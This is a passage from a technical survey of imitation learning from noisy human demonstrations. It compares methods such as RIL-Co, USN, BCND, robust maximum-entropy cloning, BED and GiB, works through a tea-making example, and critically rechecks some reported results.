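Setting λ to 0 gives a version of GAIL with a symmetric loss, whose signal disappears when the learner is 60% expert, like the data. Setting λ to 0.5 keeps the factor positive until the learner behaves exactly like the expert, as long as α is above one half. A larger λ would allow a smaller α if the learner had real examples of non-expert behavior, but RIL-Co has to predict which demonstrations are non-expert, and a larger λ gives those predictions more influence. The paper therefore uses 0.5, the smallest value that works for every α above one half.

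### Two classifiers that label for each other

RIL-Co takes its non-expert examples from the demonstrations that a classifier scores as negative. A single classifier trained on its own predictions could become more confident in its mistakes, so RIL-Co splits the demonstrations in half and trains one classifier on each half. In each round, the first classifier scores a random sample of 640 pairs from its own half. It then gives the second classifier up to 128 of the pairs it most confidently scores as non-expert, to use as negative examples. The second does the same for the first. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with the first classifier's scores as its reward.

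The proof that this leads to the expert's policy assumes that the classifier is perfect and that the learner's behavior is always a mixture of expert and non-expert behavior. The paper argues that an untrained learner resembles the non-expert and becomes more like the expert with practice. The mixture assumption matters because it lets the classifier identify which of the two groups in the demonstrations is the bad one. It is less plausible when the mistakes are coherent, because an untrained robot waving its arm at random looks no more like someone who forgets the tea bag than like someone who remembers it.

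The main experiments fit the assumption unusually well. The experimenters trained agents by reinforcement learning on the simulated HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Ant tasks and saved six versions of each agent. The best version supplied 10,000 expert pairs, and the other five supplied the non-expert data. RIL-Co trained its policy with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so early in training the policy may well have behaved like those weaker versions.

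The nominal noise rates ranged from 0 to 0.4, with the highest corresponding to an actual non-expert share of 43%. RIL-Co did best at rates of 0.2 and above, where behavior cloning and several versions of GAIL got much worse. At 0.1 it was about as good as the best of the others, and on clean data GAIL tended to do better, perhaps because the guessed labels introduce errors. Results were worse with a logistic loss, with a single classifier, or with a symmetric loss but no guessed labels, so the method needs all of these parts.

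### What each method needs

Unlike BCND, which needs only the recordings, RIL-Co also has to run its policy in the environment. In these experiments, the policy took 20 million steps in the simulator. A real robot learning to pour water at ten actions a second would need 23 days of continuous operation to take that many steps, and it would perform poorly for much of that time. RIL-Co is therefore practical mainly for tasks with a good simulator. However, training in the states that its own policy reaches does reduce compounding error.

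They also differ in the errors they assume. BCND assumes occasional wrong actions by someone who otherwise acts correctly, while RIL-Co assumes recordings from a separate, worse policy. A later comparison suggests that this difference matters. *USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) tested RIL-Co on Atari games, using a single expert recording per game with 30% or 50% of the actions changed and the states left unchanged. RIL-Co scored lower than GAIL in all 12 tests on Q*bert and Hero. On Hero, with 30% of the actions changed at random, RIL-Co scored 428 and GAIL scored 12,963. On KungFuMaster, RIL-Co scored higher than GAIL in five of six tests.

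How the data was made may explain some of the poor results. A player who chose 30% or 50% of actions wrongly would probably not reach the states in an expert's recording, so the wrong state-action pairs do not correspond to any non-expert policy. Half of the tests also used a noise rate of 50%, which is outside the range that RIL-Co assumes.

### Selecting samples by loss and uncertainty

Yu and colleagues tested their own method, USN, which uses high loss to look for wrong actions. The idea comes from image classification. When most labels are correct, networks tend to learn the correct ones first and memorize the wrong ones later, so the wrong labels have the highest losses for a while.

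USN applies to tasks with a limited set of actions. It computes the ordinary loss on a batch, then the calibration error U, which is the gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. It selects the fraction 1 − U of the batch with the highest losses. For each selected sample, it picks a random action other than the recorded one and adds a second loss that lowers the random action's probability.

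In a simulated moon landing with four possible actions, USN made behavior cloning much more robust to random errors that replaced some of the recorded actions. The table shows average rewards over five runs with these errors.

| Share of wrong actions | Behavior cloning | Behavior cloning with USN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 176 | 234 |
| 20% | 177 | 233 |
| 30% | 38 | 215 |
| 40% | −72 | 218 |

Results were similar when the errors depended on the state. In the Atari tests, adding USN to GAIL improved its average score in all 18 conditions, though not every improvement was statistically significant.

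It is less clear why the method works. With a calibration error of 0.1, the method selects 90% of the batch, so if 10% of the actions are wrong, most of the selected samples are clean. The second loss is also puzzling. Yu and colleagues reason that when a recorded action is wrong, the correct one is among the other actions, but their formula lowers the probability of one of those actions.

Suppose a table policy chooses among four actions, and 60% of the data show the correct one, with errors spread evenly over the other three. Applying the second loss to every sample leaves the best-fitting probability of the correct action at 0.6, as in ordinary cloning, while applying it only to the wrong samples lowers that probability to 0.55. The improvement must therefore come from how the second loss affects a neural network during training, not from a better final solution.

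USN also requires some knowledge of the noise rate. Yu and colleagues found that loss and calibration error rise together at all noise rates for behavior cloning, but only at rates of about 30% or higher for GAIL and about 40% or higher for the offline reinforcement learning method they tested. They recommend USN only at these noise rates.

### Clean steps can have a high loss too

Any method that down-weights or discards samples with high loss can also suppress correct actions, since the current model may predict an action poorly when it is rare or difficult. For example, closing the gripper on the tea bag may take 6 of the 1,200 steps in a recording. A model that has mostly learned to move the arm may fit those steps worst, and discarding the worst 1% could remove all of them.

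*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* raises this problem for grasping. Its filter considers both how badly a network reconstructs a sample and how the sample compares with its nearest neighbors, so that a small but dense cluster of grasps can pass as normal. In picking up an object, policies succeeded 92% of the time with the combined filter, 86% with filtering by reconstruction error alone, and 45% without filtering or restoration.

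Even the combined filter sharply reduced the policy's success rate when it was too strict. About 80% of the states and 80% of the actions were clean. The policy succeeded 91% of the time when the filter accepted the most normal-looking 50% of each, 33% when it accepted 40%, and 3% when it accepted 30%. Accepting only 40% means rejecting at least half of the clean states and actions. The method repairs some of the rejected data, but it discards pairs in which both the state and the action are rejected. At the 40% setting, it discarded 38% of all pairs.

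BCND can gradually make the same mistake. With a tabular policy, the weights only compare actions within one state, so they don't put rare states at a disadvantage. A neural network shares its parameters across states and may at first fit a rare one badly. If the ensemble gives the correct action a probability of 0.1 there and 0.9 elsewhere, each example from the rare state gets a ninth as much weight in the next round, so errors there add even less to the training loss.

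Looking at a single unusual step may not be enough to tell whether it is a mistake or a rare but correct action. The rest of the recording can help, since the tea bag usually leaves the table just after a correct grasp.

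## Weighting whole demonstrations by their agreement

Several methods use this context by giving each demonstration a single weight. Four of them come from the University of New Hampshire and build on one another. They start with small tasks described by a short list of features and move on to videos and robot cameras.

### Robust maximum-entropy cloning

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) describes a task by its features. A feature f(s, a) is a number that depends on the state and the action, such as 1 if the action puts a tea bag into an empty cup and 0 otherwise. Each feature must have the same average value under the learned policy as in the demonstrations.

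Many policies usually meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a policy in a state is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions.

It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. Picking the highest entropy avoids adding preferences that the demonstrations don't support. The resulting policy has the form

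π(a|s) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a)) / z(s),

where each feature has one coefficient λᵢ, and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To make this robust, the method gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much it counts in the feature averages. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the user assumes are trustworthy. The method looks for the weights that minimize the highest possible entropy. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy less certain, so it tends to get a low weight.

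Suppose three people put a tea bag into an empty cup and a fourth pours in water instead. If each action has its own feature, the policy adds the bag with a probability equal to the weighted share of people who added it. The table shows three ways to distribute the weights when M is 3.

| Weights of the three who agree | Weight of the fourth | Probability of adding the bag | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
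| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has the lowest entropy, so the method ignores the fourth person.

The result depends on M. If M is 4, every weight must be 1 and the method filters nothing. If M is 1, the method can give all the weight to the fourth person, because a single demonstration contains no disagreement and the entropy is again zero. M must therefore be larger than any group that agrees on a mistake. It also should not exceed the number of clean demonstrations, or some of the weight must go to bad ones. Setting M to half the pool meets both conditions whenever most demonstrations are clean.

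Even then, the clean demonstrations have to agree with one another. In the earlier pool of 100 recordings, 35 people put the tea bag in first, 25 poured the water first and 40 left out the bag. Suppose the features distinguish these three choices and M is 50. The lowest entropy, 0.50, comes from the 40 wrong recordings plus 10 from one of the clean groups. The lowest entropy using only clean recordings is 0.61, from 35 of one kind and 15 of the other.

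### The connection to trimmed losses

Hussein and colleagues point out that finding the highest-entropy policy is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation for a standard type of regression. This turns the whole problem into a single minimization over the weights and the coefficients:

(1/M) Σ w_d ℓ_d(λ),

where ℓ_d(λ) is the average of −log π(a|s) over demonstration d. For any given policy, the best choice is to give a weight of 1 to the M demonstrations with the lowest loss and 0 to the rest. Robust maximum-entropy cloning is therefore a trimmed loss, like those described earlier, except that it trims whole demonstrations instead of state-action pairs.

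This form also shows that the method can miss errors, because a demonstration raises the loss only where one policy cannot fit it together with the others. Someone who skips the tea bag acts differently from the others at that step, but then adds milk to plain hot water, a state that nobody else reaches. If every state has its own features, the policy can fit those later steps perfectly, so they add nothing to the entropy. Features shared across many states, such as whether the bag goes in before the milk, make the disagreement easier to detect.

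The minimization is not convex, so the solver may not find the best weights. Hussein and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the solver did very well in their experiments.

### Results on small tasks and a tea-making robot

In the simplest test, an agent has to cross a five-by-five grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. Hussein and colleagues report that, given two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, their method assigned a weight of 0.5 to each correct demonstration and 0 to the adversarial one. The resulting policy was 83% accurate, compared with 100% when the pool contained only two correct demonstrations. The adversarial demonstration had no weight, so it cannot have lowered the accuracy directly. But the correct demonstrations showed two different paths in the 100% test and the same path in the 83% test, so the less accurate policy may have had fewer states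 to learn from. The method also gave no weight to demonstrations of random movement, even when there were three of them and only two correct ones.

Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself up, are harder because their states are continuous. Hussein and colleagues used pools of six demonstrations and corrupted some by swapping actions as described earlier. When two were bad, the method gave those two a weight of 0 and the four correct ones a weight of 1. The bad demonstrations made behavior cloning, GAIL and two related methods perform worse. On six clean demonstrations, though, GAIL and its related methods did better than either form of cloning because they also trained on 1.5 million samples collected in the simulator.

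For the robot experiment, three people made tea 12 times each, doing the steps in any order they liked. A video-recognition network identified their actions, and seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the cup contained milk, described the state. The features recorded which actions came before which others. Every bad demonstration lacked at least one ingredient.

Ordinary cloning and the robust method both chose the correct action every time when all the demonstrations were correct. As the experimenters added bad ones, cloning became less accurate, while the robust method's accuracy held steady as long as most demonstrations were correct. A two-armed YuMi robot then made tea by following the learned policy, using individual movements that people had taught it by guiding its arms.

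These are small problems. The tea task has only 128 states, and the method handles only discrete actions.

### Finding incorrect videos

Hussein and Begum extended the approach to raw video, where nobody can list the states in advance. Their detector works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network divides each video into sub-tasks, such as adding sugar.
2. Other networks extract visual features from each sub-task and keep those that say most about the order of events.
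3. A maximum-entropy model learns to predict the sub-task from these features, and the weighting scheme described above gives each video a weight.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the weights into groups, and the videos with low weights count as incorrect.

The detector needs no labels for good and bad videos, but the segmentation network has to train on videos with labeled sub-tasks. Its segmentation is too unreliable for the simpler method of comparing the sequences of sub-tasks directly. On one dataset, the network got only 70% of the sub-tasks right, even though a sub-task counted as right with up to 30% of its frames wrong. The full detector tolerates such errors, and it was no more accurate when people segmented the videos by hand.

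The tests used two datasets. One contains videos of people making tea, and in the incorrect ones they skipped one or two of three critical steps: adding the tea bag, adding hot water and turning off the oven. The other, 50-Salads, contains 50 videos of 25 people making salad. It has no incorrect videos, so the experimenters made some by cutting out every frame of someone preparing the dressing. All the incorrect salad videos therefore contain the same mistake.

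Hussein and Begum mixed 10 correct videos with up to 8 incorrect ones and set M to half the pool. The detector found every incorrect video in every test (100% recall), but it also flagged some correct ones. The reported precision, which should be the share of flagged videos that are incorrect, is higher than their other results imply. With 10 correct and 4 incorrect tea videos, for example, they report 93% accuracy, which means one mistake in 14. Since the detector missed no incorrect videos, that mistake must have been a correct video it flagged. It therefore flagged five videos, four of them incorrect, which gives a precision of 80% rather than the reported 89%.

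| Incorrect videos in the pool | Correct tea videos lost | Tea precision, recomputed (printed) | Correct salad videos lost | Salad precision, recomputed (printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 50% (67%) | 1 of 10 | 50% (67%) |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 67% (80%) | 2 of 10 | 50% (67%) |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 80% (89%) | 2 of 10 | 67% (80%) |
| 6 | 2 of 10 | 75% (86%) | 3 of 10 | 67% (77%) |
| 8 | 2 of 10 | 80% (89%) | not tested | not tested |

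The printed values match the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in every row except the last salad test, where F1 would be 80%. The average precision is 70% for tea instead of the printed 83%, and 58% for salads instead of 73%.

Discarding up to three correct videos in ten to remove every incorrect one is reasonable if the correct videos are interchangeable. The loss is greater if the discarded videos show something unusual. As described earlier, for example, the detector gave low weights to people who added the tea bag late.

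The detector lost only one correct video, which is surprisingly few. With 10 correct videos and 1 incorrect one, M is 5.5, so an exact solution could give a weight of 1 to five correct videos, 0.5 to a sixth, and 0 to the other four. Either many sets of weights fit equally well or the solver stopped before it reached an exact minimum. Hussein and Begum suggest that the solver and poorly chosen features may have caused some of the false alarms. They also report that the results are not sensitive to M. That may be true of their solver, but the optimization problem itself is sensitive to M.

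Removing the flagged videos helped behavior cloning learn better policies for making tea. These policies also outperformed those from robust maximum-entropy cloning and from another method that gives bad demonstrations low weights during training. The salad dataset had no such test because it contains no robot movements.

### BED: using a cloned policy to find errors

BED stands for Behavior Cloning for Error Detection. It replaces the separate segmentation and feature steps with one neural network, which learns to imitate the demonstrations while learning a weight for each of them. For N demonstrations, the loss that Sojib and Begum minimize is

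c Σ wᵢAᵢ + h Σ wᵢ‖G − gᵢ‖ + q Σ wᵢ‖Z − zᵢ‖ + k(mN − Σ wᵢ)².

The term with Aᵢ measures action consistency. Aᵢ is the mean squared difference between the recorded actions in demonstration i and those the policy would take. Because Aᵢ is an average over steps, a slow demonstration counts no more than a quick one.

The next two terms compare each demonstration's final state and path with the weighted averages. The vector gᵢ is the network's internal representation of the final state, and G is the weighted average of these vectors, which estimates the goal. The vector zᵢ represents the whole path, stretched or compressed to a standard length, and Z is the weighted average path. A demonstration that ends in an unusual place or takes an unusual route therefore adds more to the loss. The constants c, h and q set the importance of actions, goals and paths.

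Without the last term, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to give every demonstration a weight of zero. That term pulls the total weight toward mN, where m is the fraction of demonstrations that the user assumes are clean. Write ℓᵢ for everything that multiplies wᵢ in the first three terms. If we hold G and Z fixed, gradient descent raises wᵢ when

ℓᵢ < 2k(mN − Σ wⱼ)

and lowers it otherwise. With 100 demonstrations, m = 0.8 and k = 1, a total weight of 79 puts the threshold at 2. This again resembles trimming, since weights on one side of the threshold move toward 1 and those on the other side toward 0. The weights start at 0.5, and at the end the algorithm rounds them to 0 or 1.

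Sojib and Begum tested BED on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with 20% bad demonstrations and m set to 0.8. They set h to zero because the path already includes the goal and some users of the real robot kept recording after finishing. The table shows how many bad demonstrations BED missed.

| Type of bad demonstration | Lift a block | Move a can | Put a nut on a peg | Close a drawer | Pick up a spoon | All tasks |
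|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User struggled but succeeded | 1 of 20 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 20 | 8% |
| User failed | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 20 | 14% |
| Mistake was deliberate | 0 of 20 | 13 of 30 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 14 | 7 of 20 | 26% |

In these tests, m equaled the true clean fraction, 0.8. BED therefore discarded as many demonstrations as were bad, so for each bad one it kept, it discarded a good one. On the nut task with failed attempts, it kept 7 bad demonstrations and discarded 7 good ones, and the corruption rate fell from 20% to about 9%.

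### What happens when m is wrong

If m is wrong, BED makes errors even when it ranks the demonstrations perfectly. Sojib and Begum varied the number of failed attempts in a pool of 150 demonstrations of the can task from 15 to 60, or 10% to 40%. With m set to 0.6, BED had to flag 60 demonstrations. It caught every failed attempt when there were 15, 30 or 45, and missed 5 when there were 60. But when there were only 15, it also discarded 45 good demonstrations, a third of the good ones.

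With m at 0.8, BED flagged only 30 demonstrations. The reported numbers of missed demonstrations are 1, 3, 1 and 0 as the number of bad ones rises from 15 to 60. The last two cannot be full counts, because BED must miss at least 15 when 45 are bad and at least 30 when 60 are bad. With 60 bad, at least a quarter of the 120 demonstrations it kept were bad. The reported numbers may count only the errors beyond those that m made unavoidable.

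A further test on the same task ran BED with m set to zero, which removed the target number of demonstrations to keep.

| Bad demonstrations out of 150 | Bad ones missed | Good ones discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 45 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 0 | 3 |

This is encouraging because users rarely know the clean fraction, but it is hard to see why it worked. When m is zero, setting all the weights to zero minimizes every term in the published loss, so an exact minimum would discard the whole dataset. Sojib and Begum report this problem on simulated walking and running tasks when they left out the term containing m. The good results on the can task must therefore depend on something else, such as when training stopped.

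### Policy success with and without BED

Filtering with BED substantially improved the policies. The table shows success rates for cloning with a memory of earlier steps, trained on datasets in which 20% of the demonstrations were failed attempts. It also includes BCND.

| Task | Clean data | Corrupted data | Corrupted data filtered by BED | BCND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 71% | 90% | 22% |
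| Move a can | 69% | 59% | 67% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 57% | 23% | 52% | 0% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pick up a spoon | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

On the nut task, BED missed 7 of the 20 bad demonstrations, but success still returned nearly to its level on clean data. A filter can therefore be useful without being very accurate.

As noted earlier, BCND used a simpler policy and was not tuned, so its results are weaker evidence about weighting by likelihood than they seem. A fair test would use the same type of policy and similar tuning for both methods.

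The comparison on simulated walking and running is fairer, because cloning and BCND used the same type of network. The pools contained 20 expert demonstrations and 5 with random actions, and BED used only the action term. On Walker2d, filtering with BED raised the cloned policy's reward from 2,446 to 5,159, close to the 5,452 that cloning earned from clean data. BCND earned 423. Filtering helped less on Ant and HalfCheetah, where cloning from the corrupted data already did fairly well.

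### GiB: keeping the good parts

A person who fumbles one step of a long task may do all the others well, and BED throws those steps away too. Good in Bad (GiB), by Sojib and colleagues, discards individual subtasks instead:

1. Run BED to learn an internal representation of the states and a weight of 0 or 1 for each demonstration.
2. Divide every demonstration into the same number of subtasks.
3. For each subtask, find the mean μ and covariance Σ of the states in the demonstrations that BED accepted.
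4. Measure how far each state z in every demonstration lies from that mean, and average the distances over the subtask.
5. Discard the ρ subtasks with the largest average distance, and train a policy on the rest.

The measure in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

which takes into account how much good demonstrations vary in each direction. Suppose that good grasps vary sideways with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters and in height with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. If the two vary independently, a grasp that is 4 centimeters off to the side has a distance of 0.8, while one that is 4 centimeters too high has a distance of 4.

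GiB scores all the demonstrations, including those that BED accepted, so it can also remove a bad subtask from an otherwise good demonstration. In one coffee-making example, the distance was high while the user picked up the coffee pod incorrectly and lower while the user put it into the machine. GiB could then discard the pickup and keep the insertion.

The distance also jumped when the robot nudged the pod upright, then declined over the next 200 steps. That nudge was a recovery, which is rare in the data but useful to learn. Averaging over a subtask reduces the effect of a short jump like this, but GiB has no explicit way to tell a recovery from an error. Sojib and colleagues propose adding one.

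They trained policies on filtered data for four simulated tasks and a real one, in which a robot arm puts broccoli in a drawer and closes the drawer. The dataset for the real task had 40 good demonstrations and 20 bad ones in which two of the researchers imitated common mistakes. The comparison included DemInf, from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025). DemInf scores whole demonstrations by the mutual information between states and actions, which is high when actions vary but the state predicts them well. The table shows success rates.

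| Task | All data | Known bad demonstrations removed | DemInf | BED | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 34% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 73% | 79% | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Make coffee | 73% | 81% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Kitchen, seven subtasks | 79% | 77% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Broccoli in a drawer (real robot) | 15% | 15% | 40% | 45% | 70% |

In simulation, GiB's average success rate was 73%, compared with 71% for BED and 65% without a filter. The difference from BED is small for results averaged over three training runs. On the kitchen task, removing every known bad demonstration did slightly worse than keeping everything, which supports the idea that bad demonstrations can contain useful parts. But GiB did no better there than BED, which discards whole demonstrations.

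GiB's advantage was much larger on the real robot, where it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and BED in 18. But the policy trained only on the 40 good demonstrations, which are what a perfect filter would keep, succeeded in 3 of 20. BED can differ from a perfect filter only by keeping some bad demonstrations or discarding some good ones, yet its success rate was three times as high. Some of the bad demonstrations may have been worth keeping whole, or the results may vary a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering.

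The user has to choose ρ as well as m. On the nut task, which has 70 demonstrations of two subtasks each, success was highest when GiB removed 40 of the 140 subtasks. Finding the best value by trial requires training and testing several policies, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

Dividing demonstrations into subtasks can also go wrong. On the real robot, a script sets the boundaries by detecting events such as the gripper opening or the arm rising above a certain height. If a user drops the broccoli and tries again, the script may put the boundaries in the wrong places, and later subtasks may not line up with those of other users. Sojib and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it affects the users whose demonstrations GiB is supposed to rescue.

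Fitting one mean and covariance to each subtask can give misleading distances when a subtask can be done correctly in two ways. If half of the users grasp a pot by its left handle and half by its right, the mean lies between the handles. A gripper that closes on the middle of the pot could then be closer to the mean than either correct grasp. In the earlier test with a pot, BED's learned representation put the two grasps together, which should reduce this problem, but correct methods might stay apart with another task or network.

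GiB still needs most whole demonstrations to be good, because it measures every subtask against the demonstrations that BED accepted. If BED accepts the demonstrations that leave out the tea bag, GiB will treat adding the bag as an error.

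## What estimators do when corrupted demonstrations are the majority

A single decision is enough to compare the methods. A gripper holds a tea bag over an empty cup, and 100 people each record one action. The correct action is to drop the bag in. Suppose first that everyone who gets it wrong puts the bag aside, and that 60, 50 or 40 people get it right.

### When the wrong actions agree

Behavior cloning copies the proportions in the demonstrations, so it drops the bag with probability 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4. A policy that perfectly optimizes GAIL's adversarial objective does the same.

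BCND multiplies the odds of the correct action in each round by the ratio of correct to wrong recordings. With 40 correct recordings and 60 wrong ones, that ratio is 2/3, so the probability of dropping the bag falls from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.16 and finally 0.12. Liu and colleagues warn that if outliers have a large weight after one round, the next round increases their influence.

Robust Behavior Cloning can do even worse than cloning. If each batch is a single pair, 60 of the 100 batches show the wrong action and the median batch is one of them, so the robot always puts the bag aside. With random batches of three from a large dataset in the same proportions, the median batch has one correct action and two wrong ones, and the robot drops the bag a third of the time. With batches of ten, it drops the bag with probability 0.4, the same as with cloning. The method's theorems don't cover these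 cases, because the limit on batch size rules out corruption rates above one third.

Entropy weighting selects the M recordings that agree best. If M is half the pool, or 50, all of them can come from the 60 wrong recordings, with an entropy of zero. A selection that includes all 40 correct recordings must also include 10 wrong ones, which raises the entropy to 0.50. Setting M to 40, the true number of clean recordings, doesn't help, because any 40 wrong recordings have an entropy of zero, as do the 40 correct ones. A solver that starts from the cloned policy would probably select the wrong ones, because they fit that policy better.

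BED has a similar problem. Suppose the correct action is 1, the wrong one is 0, and only the action-consistency term is used. All the weights start out equal, so the policy first fits the average, 0.4. The squared error is then 0.36 for a correct recording and 0.16 for a wrong one, so training shifts weight toward the wrong ones.

The table gives the probability of dropping the bag. "Tie" means two answers fit equally well, so the result depends on the starting point or how the program breaks ties. The results for RIL-Co assume perfect classifiers.

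| Method | 60 correct | 50 correct | 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| BCND, five rounds | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Robust Behavior Cloning, single pairs | 1 | tie | 0 |
| Robust Behavior Cloning, batches of three | 0.67 | tie | 0.33 |
| Entropy weighting, M = 50 | 1 | tie | 0 |
| RIL-Co | 1 | tie | 0 |

In every row, the first and last numbers add up to 1. None of these methods uses information about which action is correct, so swapping the two groups swaps the answers. If a method does better than cloning when 60 recordings are correct, it does worse than cloning by the same amount when 40 are.

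An engineer who chooses a robust method is therefore betting that most demonstrations are clean. Suppose the engineer believes the clean share is either 60% or 40%, and assigns probability p to 60%. A method that always follows the majority chooses correctly with probability p, while cloning does so with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). The robust method is better if p is above one half.

If a task requires ten such decisions in a row and every one has to be right, cloning succeeds 0.6% of the time when 60% of the demonstrations are clean and 0.01% of the time when 40% are. Cloning is nearly useless in both cases, so using the robust method instead risks little. Cloning is safer when the robot can try again after a mistake, as with the empty kettle.

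Small datasets can also end up with a corrupted majority by chance. If each person has a 55% chance of getting the action right, more than half of the recordings are wrong in 25% of datasets with 20 recordings and in 7% of datasets with 200.

### Why RIL-Co settles on the larger group

RIL-Co's training data change as the policy learns, and its labels stay the right way round only while the factor α − κ(1 − λ) is positive. Here κ is the share of expert behavior in the policy's attempts. With λ at 0.5 and a clean share α of 0.4, the factor is 0.4 − 0.5κ. It reaches zero when the policy drops the bag 80% of the time and is negative above that rate.

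Suppose the untrained policy behaves like the non-expert, as *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* assumes, and the classifier starts with the right labels. At first the classifier rewards dropping the bag, and the policy improves. Half of the classifier's second pile is the policy's own attempts, so once the policy drops the bag more than 80% of the time, over 40% of that pile is correct behavior. That is a larger share than in the demonstrations, so the best classifier now scores dropping the bag as non-expert.

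The reversal then reinforces itself, because RIL-Co takes its non-expert examples from the lowest-scoring demonstrations, which are now the 40 correct ones. The classifier now labels putting the bag aside as "expert" behavior. This behavior makes up 0.6 of the data, so the factor for the swapped labels is 0.6 − 0.5κ′, where κ′ is how often the policy puts the bag aside.

| How often the policy drops the bag | Factor with correct labels | Factor with swapped labels |
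|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The swapped factor is positive in every row, so the classifier keeps its swapped labels while the policy learns to put the bag aside every time, and nothing reverses this. The correct solution isn't stable in this way, because the labels flip before the policy reaches it.

A policy that starts by choosing at random could go wrong even sooner. If the first guessed labels are no better than chance, half of the second pile is an ordinary sample of demonstrations, which is 40% correct, and the other half is 50% correct. The second pile is then 45% correct, compared with 40% for the demonstrations, so the first classifier already has its labels swapped. This analysis assumes that the classifiers train perfectly in every round, and real ones may not follow this pattern exactly.

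Real examples of the non-expert's behavior would solve the problem. RIL-Co would no longer need its classifier to identify bad demonstrations, so a reversed classifier couldn't corrupt its own training data. With λ at 0.5, the policy would hover around 80% correct. With λ at 0.7, the factor would be 0.4 − 0.3κ, which never falls below 0.1, so the policy could become fully correct.

If both the non-expert's distribution and α are known, the expert's distribution follows by subtraction:

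ρ_expert = (ρ_data − (1 − α) ρ_non-expert) / α.

The non-expert never drops the bag, so the expert's probability of dropping it is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0)/0.4 = 1. The formula works for any clean share α above zero, but a small share magnifies errors. At α = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the measured frequency of an action becomes an error of 0.2 in the expert's estimated probability of taking that action.

### When the wrong actions differ

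Now suppose 40 people drop the bag in and the other 60 make six different mistakes, ten people each. The clean share is still 40%, but dropping the bag in is now by far the most common action.

| Method | Probability of dropping the bag |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.40 |
| BCND, five rounds | 0.99 |
| Entropy weighting, M = 50 | 0.80 |
| Entropy weighting, M = 40 | 1 |
| Robust Behavior Cloning, single pairs | 0.40 |
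| RIL-Co | no stable answer |

BCND now raises the probability of the correct action from 0.40 to 0.73, 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99 in successive rounds. Each round quadruples the ratio of that probability to the probability of any one mistake.

With M at 50, entropy weighting selects all 40 correct recordings and fills the remaining places with recordings from ten people who made the same mistake. Setting M to the true clean count of 40 does help this time, because only the correct recordings then have an entropy of zero.

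The median does no better than cloning. A policy that always takes the correct action, dropping the bag, loses to one that spreads its probability over the six mistakes, because the latter fits 60% of the pairs better. A policy that avoids the correct action loses to one that favors it along with any two of the mistakes, which together also cover 60% of the pairs. The best compromise between these two extremes gives the correct action a probability of exactly 0.40.

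RIL-Co also needs the expert's demonstrations to make up more than half of the data. Its factor depends on the expert's share, whether or not the mistakes agree, so it still changes sign when the policy is 80% correct. No single mistake is stable either, because an action with a 10% share has a factor of 0.1 − 0.5κ, which turns negative once the policy takes that action more than 20% of the time. The theory doesn't determine where training would end.

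Whether imitation learning fails when most demonstrations are corrupted therefore depends on both the data and the method. BCND follows the most common action, so with six equally common mistakes it needs just over one seventh of the data to be clean. Entropy weighting follows the recordings that fill its quota with the least disagreement. The median and RIL-Co need more than half of the data to show the correct behavior, even if each mistake is far less common.

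Real demonstrators are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose 40 people are correct, 35 share one mistake and the other 25 are spread evenly over five more. BCND ends with a probability of 0.66 on the correct action. If 45 people share the mistake and only 15 make other ones, it ends at 0.36, below cloning's 0.40. The clean share is the same in both datasets, and the result changes because ten more people make the shared mistake.

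### Tests with a corrupted majority

Few experiments have tested coherent errors above 50%. Hussein and colleagues did so in Mountain Car and Acrobot, using demonstrations whose actions were the opposite of the correct ones. When these outnumbered the correct demonstrations, every method they compared, including their own, produced a "random-like" policy.

The tea example predicts that entropy weighting will instead produce a policy that is confidently wrong in every state. The difference may arise because such a policy and a random one get about the same score. In the standard versions of both tasks, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. In Mountain Car, a policy that always does the opposite of the right thing brakes whenever the car builds up speed, so it never gets out of the valley. A random policy hardly ever gets out either, so both get about the lowest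 possible score.

The theory predicts random-like behavior from plain cloning. With two correct demonstrations and four reversed ones, for instance, it would choose the right action a third of the time. Determining whether entropy weighting acted randomly or consistently chose wrong actions would require comparing its actions with the expert's in each state. Hussein and colleagues don't report that comparison, or the value of M they used.

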